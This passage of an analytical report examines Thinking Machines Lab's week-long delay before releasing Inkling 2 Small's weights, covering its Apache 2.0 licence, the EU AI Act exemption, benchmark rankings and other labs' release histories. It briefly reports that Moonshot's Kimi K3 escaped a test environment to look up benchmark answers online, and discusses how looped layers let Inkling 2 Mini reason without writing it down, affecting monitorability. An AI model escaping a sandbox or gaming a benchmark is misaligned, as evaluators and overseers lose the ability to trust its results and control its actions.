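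Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, follows a rule of that kind in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first proprietary model with at least the same score. By that measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. If a model with a similar lag were announced a week before its weights came out, counting from the announcement would make the lag look about 11% shorter.

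### What the company published

The release contains what people need to run and change the model, but not what they would need to make it again.

| Component | Public? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Four-bit files of about 393 gigabytes, and an eight-bit version |
| Licence | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Code to run the model | Yes | Support for vLLM, an open-source program for serving models |
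| Description of the design | Yes | In the model card |
| Training data | No | General descriptions, written for the first Inkling |
| Training code | Apparently not | The company does not seem to have released it |
| Fine-tuning tools | In part | Public example programs that rely on Tinker |

The code for running the model saves users the work of reconstructing its design from a written description. According to RigBase, people who ran the official files on four of Nvidia's DGX Spark computers used a version of vLLM that Thinking Machines had packaged, with an outside group's patch for that hardware.

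Fine-tuning the model without Tinker takes more effort. The company's example programs show how to prepare data and write a training loop, but they call functions that run on Tinker's machines. Anyone training the published weights elsewhere has to replace those functions.

Thinking Machines Lab has disclosed very little about its training data. Its *Training Data Documentation* for the first Inkling mentions removing duplicates and low-quality material, using synthetic data, and starting data collection in 2025. In a separate summary of that model's training content, the company reported using crawlers to collect web pages but entered "N/A" for their names. It also acquired text, images, audio and video from third parties it did not name. Simon Willison, who read the company's documentation when the first Inkling came out, found "almost nothing of interest in it".

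The company does not appear to have disclosed more about the data for Inkling 2 Small, so outsiders can't look up whether the training data included answers to public tests or whether the company filtered out dangerous biology. They can test the finished model for signs of either, but that is slower and less certain than reading a list of sources.

### The licence and the policy beside it

Apache 2.0 is one of the most permissive licences in common use. It grants free, worldwide and irrevocable rights to the work. It also covers any patents the contributors hold that the work would otherwise infringe, although a user who sues over patents in the work loses that protection. People who redistribute the work must pass on the licence and notices and mark any files they changed. The licence grants no right to the company's trademarks and provides no warranty.

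The licence doesn't require anyone to share improvements. The insurer with ten thousand old claims could merge its adapter into Inkling 2 Small, keep the merged weights private and sell access to the model.

Thinking Machines also has a use policy that is hard to reconcile with the Apache 2.0 licence. The *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated 15 July 2026, states that anyone who downloads or uses the company's weights, or a modified version of them, agrees to a long list of restrictions. For example, users may not create malicious code or disable the model's safeguards to produce prohibited content. They also may not let a model make decisions without human involvement when those decisions affect a person's rights, and the policy lists insurance as an example. The insurer could therefore break the policy by letting its fine-tuned model settle claims on its own, although Apache 2.0 doesn't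 prohibit this.

The policy predates Inkling 2 Small, but its wording covers any weights the company makes available. The company reserves the right to change the policy at any time, whereas the rights under Apache 2.0 are permanent.

A user raised the conflict on Thinking Machines Lab's Hugging Face page for the first Inkling, arguing that the company should either state the extra terms more clearly, for instance in the NOTICE file that Apache 2.0 provides for, or stop using the Apache label. A NOTICE file would not solve the problem, because under Apache 2.0 it is for information only and does not modify the licence. Thinking Machines probably needs a different licence if it wants the restrictions to bind everyone, since under plain Apache 2.0 the policy can be little more than a request to people who download the weights. No court appears to have decided which document prevails.

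The operator of an independent Hugging Face mirror of Thinking Machines Lab's first Inkling has already acted on the permissive reading. The mirror offers the same materials under Apache 2.0, and its operator states that it adds no restrictions on use.

The mirror also shows why deleting a repository does not withdraw a model from circulation. If Thinking Machines deleted its own files for Inkling 2 Small, other people's copies would still work, and the licence would still let those people share them. By 24 November, RigBase's list of speed measurements linked to several converted versions stored under other people's accounts.

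A stricter licence would have given the company grounds to sue but no practical way to stop most users. Özcan and colleagues point to Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it. They conclude that access to the weights matters more for governance than what the licence forbids.

### Open weights without open source

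"Open source" has a stricter meaning than "downloadable", though people often use it for any model they can download. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. A system qualifies only if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission.

The developer also has to supply what people need to exercise those freedoms:

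- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Under this definition, developers must describe all of the data, including how they obtained and filtered it, and say where others can get the parts that are available. They don't have to publish the data itself, since some of it may be private or under copyright.

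The Initiative does not appear to have assessed Inkling 2 Small, so the following is this report's own analysis. During the week before the weights were released, the model clearly did not meet the definition, because customers could use it under the company's terms but could not inspect the weights or share the model.

The published Inkling 2 Small is an open-weight model but not an open-source one in the Initiative's sense. It meets the requirement for parameters and comes with the code to run them. But the only information about the training data is that it came from the open internet and unnamed third parties, which is not enough for a skilled person to build anything equivalent. The training code also seems to be missing, and if the use policy is binding, people are not free to use the model for any purpose.

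Many of its rivals would fail for the same reasons. Özcan and colleagues note that developers often call a release open when they have withheld the training data or the full code. They want developers to specify which components they share, because people need different components. The insurer can do nearly everything it wants with the weights and a permissive licence. A researcher who wants to know why the model learned some behaviour would benefit much more from the data.

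### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

Whether the model is open-weight has practical consequences under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and give certain information to companies that build on the model. Article 53(2) exempts providers of some open models from these two duties. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. It must also publish the parameters, including the weights, and information about the model's architecture and use.

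This test is easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's, because the provider does not have to publish training code or enough detail about the data to rebuild the model. The exemption is also narrow, because an exempt provider still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training content.

A recital in the Act's preamble excludes AI components from the exemption if a provider offers them for a price or otherwise monetises them. The European Commission interprets this in its July 2025 guidelines to mean that a provider can't claim the exemption if people have to pay to reach the model, including through a hosting platform that charges for access. Selling optional services alongside a model that people can get and use for free does not by itself rule out the exemption.

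No authority appears to have applied these rules to Inkling 2 Small. On a plain reading, the model did not qualify during the closed week, since its weights were not public and people could fine-tune it only through Tinker, a paid service. The company's intention to publish the weights a week later would not have changed this, because Article 53(2) covers models that a provider has released. If European customers could use the model on Tinker that week, Thinking Machines had no open-source exemption from the documentation duties.

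The company's position is much stronger now that the weights are public, Apache 2.0 grants the required freedoms, and the model card describes the architecture. Tinker still charges for training, but people can get the model without it. So Inkling 2 Small probably meets the basic conditions, with two uncertainties.

Thinking Machines' use policy forbids a long list of uses, so a regulator might question whether the model is really available under a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, but Thinking Machines imposes neither limit.

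The other is the amount of computation that went into training. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A standard estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For the first Inkling, this gives 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, slightly above the threshold. Inkling 2 Small has only 17 billion active parameters, so its pre-training would have crossed the threshold only with about 98 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as the first Inkling used. If it was trained on a similar amount of text to the first Inkling, it would be well below the threshold. The estimate is rough, and a provider can contest the presumption, but Inkling 2 Small may have a better claim to the exemption than the first Inkling, even though it is newer and more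 capable.

### Where the model ranks now

The rank that Artificial Analysis projected in November is out of date. On 3 December 2026, Raschka compared models on the firm's Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models with 337 points, and Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323. The best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Raschka did not list a score for Inkling 2 Small, but as an American open-weight model it must rank below Ergo on that index.

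Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. If Inkling 2 Small took first place outside China when its weights came out, it held that place for less than three weeks.

The gap between Ergo and Inkling 2 Small depends heavily on the test. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported on the Agent Arena Index, which combines users' experience with task results from millions of sessions. Ergo scored 1,108 on agent tasks, only four points more than Inkling 2 Small. It ranked fourth among the open models, so Inkling 2 Small was fifth at best, though it was ahead of Ergo in general chat. Ergo is much larger, with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as Inkling 2 Small.

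Amazon (2026) reported a wider gap in its launch post. On a set of private tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo scored 65.4, Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6 and Inkling 2 Small 51.3, which put Inkling 2 Small third among the open-weight models Amazon tested. Amazon chose those tasks, so the result may favour its own model. But Ergo also led by 70.0 to 45.6 on AutomationBench-AA, for which Amazon used scores from an independent leaderboard.

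Small differences in these rankings deserve little weight. Inkling 2 Small scored 67.3% on the coding test DeepSWE when Amazon ran it, but Thinking Machines had reported 72.1% in November. The two companies may have used different versions or settings. Their results for the same model differ by nearly five points, while Ergo's 74.2% is only about two points above Thinking Machines' figure.

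## How does the one-week delay compare with other releases?

Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small's weights about a week after launching the model. Other developers have published weights on launch day, twelve days later or nine months later, and some have promised weights and never released them. The delay was unusual for Thinking Machines because, of its four Inkling models, it offered only Inkling 2 Small in finished form before people could download the weights.

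| Model | Launch or first preview | Weights published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July 2026 | 15 July 2026 | None |
| Inkling-Small | 15 July 2026 (preview) | 30 July 2026 | 15 days |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | About 12 November 2026 | About 7 days |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | None |

Inkling-Small had the longest gap. Thinking Machines Lab had promised the weights after testing, but testing was probably not the only reason for the wait, because the lab was also still training the model. When it released the weights, it said it had continued reinforcement learning on coding tasks for two weeks, starting from the preview version. If this training began on the day of the preview, it left about one day to test the final weights. But the training may have begun earlier, and testers could have worked on intermediate versions, so the dates don't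 show that anyone rushed the tests.

### Capability or unfinished tests?

The company delayed the open weights of its strongest finished model. Inkling 2 Small scored far above both July models on Artificial Analysis's index, and it solved 72.1% of the tasks on the coding test DeepSWE, compared with 48.2% for Inkling 2 Mini. The delay fits a policy of more caution with more capable models, but it is weak evidence for one, because picking one of the four models at random would select the strongest a quarter of the time.

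Unfinished testing explains the gaps at least as well, and it is the reason the company gave. The company evaluated the safety of the first Inkling "ahead of release", according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-NVFP4*, and the weights came out at once. The company was still testing Inkling-Small and Inkling 2 Small when it first showed them, and it released their weights later.

The launch post for Inkling 2 Mini doesn't explain why the model needed no waiting period when Inkling 2 Small had needed one two weeks earlier. The launch posts for the three earlier models each have a section on safety, but Mini's has one on monitorability instead, meaning how well people can follow what the model is doing. The company could have reported its other safety tests in the separate model card, so this doesn't show that it skipped them.

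Mini's design gave the company a particular reason to study monitorability. Most language models pass each token through their layers once, but Mini runs its middle layers three times. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Mini has 3.4 billion active parameters, or 5.4 billion per token counting repeats. The two extra passes add 2 billion, so the repeated layers must hold about 1 billion. Looping lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down, and people who oversee a model rely partly on what it writes.

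To measure the effect, the company trained a research version that can run with different numbers of loops. It estimated that the length of task the model could handle without written reasoning rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. More loops also made the model's written reasoning shorter, but it stayed legible. Tests for sabotage showed no upward trend as the company added loops. These results are relevant to whether people can oversee Mini, but they don't measure how much it would help an attacker.

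Mini's release was in one respect harder to justify under the marginal-risk test than Inkling 2 Small's, because Inkling 2 Small had equally strong open-weight rivals. Mini beat every open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters on DeepSWE, and it needs only about 20 gigabytes of memory. Company researchers ran it on a laptop during a flight, without an internet connection. On 20 November, a person who wanted a coding model that no provider could monitor could run a better one on their laptop than they could the day before.

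The company can correctly reply that Mini is much weaker than models an attacker could run on rented machines, and this probably matters more for serious attacks. But someone who wants to avoid leaving records with a hosting company might still prefer to run Mini on a laptop. The same-day release is defensible, but it needed a separate justification because Mini's small size isn't enough.

Four releases are too few to tell which of the two explanations is right. If the company completes outside tests of a stronger model and then publishes its weights on launch day, it would be more likely that unfinished testing caused the delay.

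### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its unexplained twelve days

The closest comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI launched in its apps and through its API on 23 October 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised the full weights "by Nov 4". It met that date, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next morning.

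Moonshot does not seem to have given a reason for the twelve-day delay. It did describe a safety measure, but one it had taken before the launch. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

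Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points), but they moved the new model from above DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it. In effect, Moonshot applied a marginal-risk test to one dangerous skill and published the scores. Thinking Machines explained why its weights would come later but gave no comparable score. Moonshot's scores are more useful than that explanation for judging how dangerous the weights are, although Moonshot designed and ran the test itself.

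Moonshot's twelve-day delay may have had practical causes. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, and hosts and chip makers need time to prepare for a model that large. TechNode reported that Huawei had announced support for running the model on its chips. A wish to be the model's only seller for those twelve days, as Thinking Machines was with its model for a week, could also explain the delay, as could final checks.

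Moonshot's customers could do less while they waited for the weights. The launch announcement offered K3.1 Pro in apps and through the API but didn't mention fine-tuning, whereas Tinker customers could train Inkling 2 Small from the first day. Moonshot also called K3.1 Pro an "open-weight model" on launch day, when *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) correctly described it as "not yet open weights". Thinking Machines was more careful and called its own weights closed.

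Andreas Maier, who writes a newsletter about AI, also objected to the label. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) wrote that until the weights arrived, "open-weight" described only an intention and nobody outside the company could check its numbers. He was right about the label but overstated the problem with the numbers, since hosted access is enough to run most benchmarks and Willison reported an independent score from Artificial Analysis on launch day. The 90.5% figure is hard to check even now because it belongs to a version that Moonshot didn't release.

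When Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small and began the week's wait, anyone with enough hardware could already download a far more capable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% in Moonshot's tests, while Inkling 2 Small scored 13% in Artificial Analysis's. The testers may have used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

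### OpenAI waited before launching gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, the day it launched the model, so there was no period when people could use it only through a host. OpenAI had planned to launch in mid-July, but on 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay for more safety tests and gave no new date. The release came about three weeks later than planned, after the worst-case tests of gpt-oss in biology and computer security.

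OpenAI and Thinking Machines both wanted to finish testing before they gave up control of the weights. OpenAI held back the whole model, so its customers waited three more weeks but never had to build on a model whose weights might not be released. Tinker customers could start work a week before the weights came out, with a small risk that the release would not happen. OpenAI's approach also made it easier to respond to a bad test result, because nobody outside the company was relying on the model yet.

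Altman's delay of gpt-oss shows that a developer can postpone a release for more testing without much lasting damage. Few people now remember that it was late. Thinking Machines could have done the same in November if the testers had needed another two weeks.

### GPT-2's nine months in 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2 much more slowly six years earlier because it feared that people would use the model, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. In its report on the first Inkling, Axios noted that Mira Murati worked at OpenAI then and suggested that her new company might similarly decide on releases model by model.

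OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes and published the smallest first:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the version published |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

GPT-2's staged release took 264 days. It ended exactly seven years before Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small. Inkling 2 Small has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 model.

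OpenAI's staged release differed from Thinking Machines' release in November 2026. OpenAI published weights at every step, so it could never undo a step, but each set belonged to a model weaker than the full one. It had no commercial service through which the public could use the largest version. Thinking Machines let people use the full model immediately and delayed only the ability to copy it. This method tells a developer more about how people will use the model it plans to release, whereas OpenAI had to guess how far its observations of smaller versions would apply to the full one.

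OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions, and it reported its findings in November 2019. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter version (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale). Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by then.

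Nine months gave researchers time for studies that nobody could finish in a week, such as the survey. It found a small difference in credibility between the two largest versions, which was a reason to think that releasing the largest would add little harm. The lack of observed misuse was weaker evidence, because people who wanted to flood the internet with text could have been waiting for a better model, or OpenAI could have failed to notice misuse.

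OpenAI also couldn't stop others from releasing a similar model during its delay. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, which they estimated took about $50,000 of computing. After that, OpenAI could no longer keep a model of that kind out of circulation by withholding its own weights. Comparable open-weight models existed before Inkling 2 Small launched, so a nine-month delay would have prevented little misuse while depriving honest users of a great deal.

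### Promised weights that haven't arrived

Elon Musk's company xAI has kept some of its promises to release model weights and missed others. On 11 March 2024, Musk said that xAI would release its model Grok that week, and the weights of Grok 1 came out six days later under the Apache 2.0 license.

xAI did worse with a longer promised delay. In August 2025, it published the weights of Grok 2.5, and Musk wrote that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months", as quoted in The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025). That meant February 2026. Early that month, Musk answered "Yes" when asked about making Grok 3 openly available. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported that this confirmation fulfilled the earlier pledge, but Musk had only promised the model again without releasing it.

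xAI had still not released Grok 3's weights about a year after the original statement, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion. That is a weak source, but there is no sign of a later release. If xAI has not published the weights, they were more than nine months overdue by early December 2026.

By then the model was almost two years old. Weights lose much of their practical value within months because newer open-weight models outperform them. A developer who releases promised weights late may satisfy historians and some researchers, but most customers will have switched to other models.

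The problem with the Grok 2.5 release was its licence. Musk called the model open source, but xAI had attached restrictive, non-commercial terms, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*. The insurer that wants to settle claims with a fine-tuned model would have received the weights but not been allowed to use them in its business.

Announcing a permissive licence doesn't guarantee a release either. In February 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team said it planned to release two of its largest models, QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max, soon under Apache 2.0. It does not appear to have released either. The team has released many smaller models, including several that Tinker offers, but has generally kept its Max models closed. In mid-November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte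 to US Rivals*. Given this record, customers who need the weights can't count on a later release.

### How far a promise of weights can be relied on

| Promise | Stated timing | Stated condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | That week | None | Kept in six days |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Soon | None | No sign of a release |
| Grok 3 | About six months | None | No sign of a release |
| Inkling-Small | After testing | Testing | Kept in 15 days |
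| Kimi K3.1 Pro | By 4 November | None | Kept in 12 days |
| Inkling 2 Small | The following week | Outside safety testing | Kept in about a week |

The promises with a deadline less than two weeks away were all kept. These are a few well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate, but there are good reasons why short deadlines are more likely to be kept. A developer who promises a release within a week has usually finished the model and prepared the files. Over six months, plans, staff and competition can change. Missing a deadline is also more embarrassing when customers still remember the announcement.

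A company's incentives seem to be a better guide to whether it will release a model's weights than how firmly it words the promise. Thinking Machines wrote only that it "intended" to release the weights, while Musk wrote that Grok 3 "will be" open. But Thinking Machines presents its models as something customers can make their own, and a broken promise in November would have damaged the reputation Tinker depends on. xAI mainly sells access to its newest models and loses little if an old one stays closed.

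Naming a licence lets customers know what they will be allowed to do if the weights arrive, though the Qwen case shows that it doesn't make a release more likely. The insurer knew from the Apache 2.0 licence that it could sell a product based on Inkling 2 Small, but it couldn't tell whether the same was true of Grok from the words "open source" in a social media post.

Conditions are more awkward because customers want a date they can plan around, while people worried about misuse want the developer to delay the release if the tests go badly. To have any effect, a safety condition must make the promised date somewhat less certain. Publishing the stop conditions would have reduced this conflict by letting customers estimate the risk of a delay.

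The insurer could sensibly have started work on 6 November because it would have lost little if Thinking Machines had not released the weights as promised. It would still have had its claims, training program and tests. Repeating its supervised run on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights were already public, would have cost at most about $110 on Tinker (22 million tokens at $4.98 per million), plus staff time to test the new version. Repeating the larger reinforcement-learning run could have cost about $17,000, so waiting a week for the weights was the better choice for that run unless the insurer was in a hurry.
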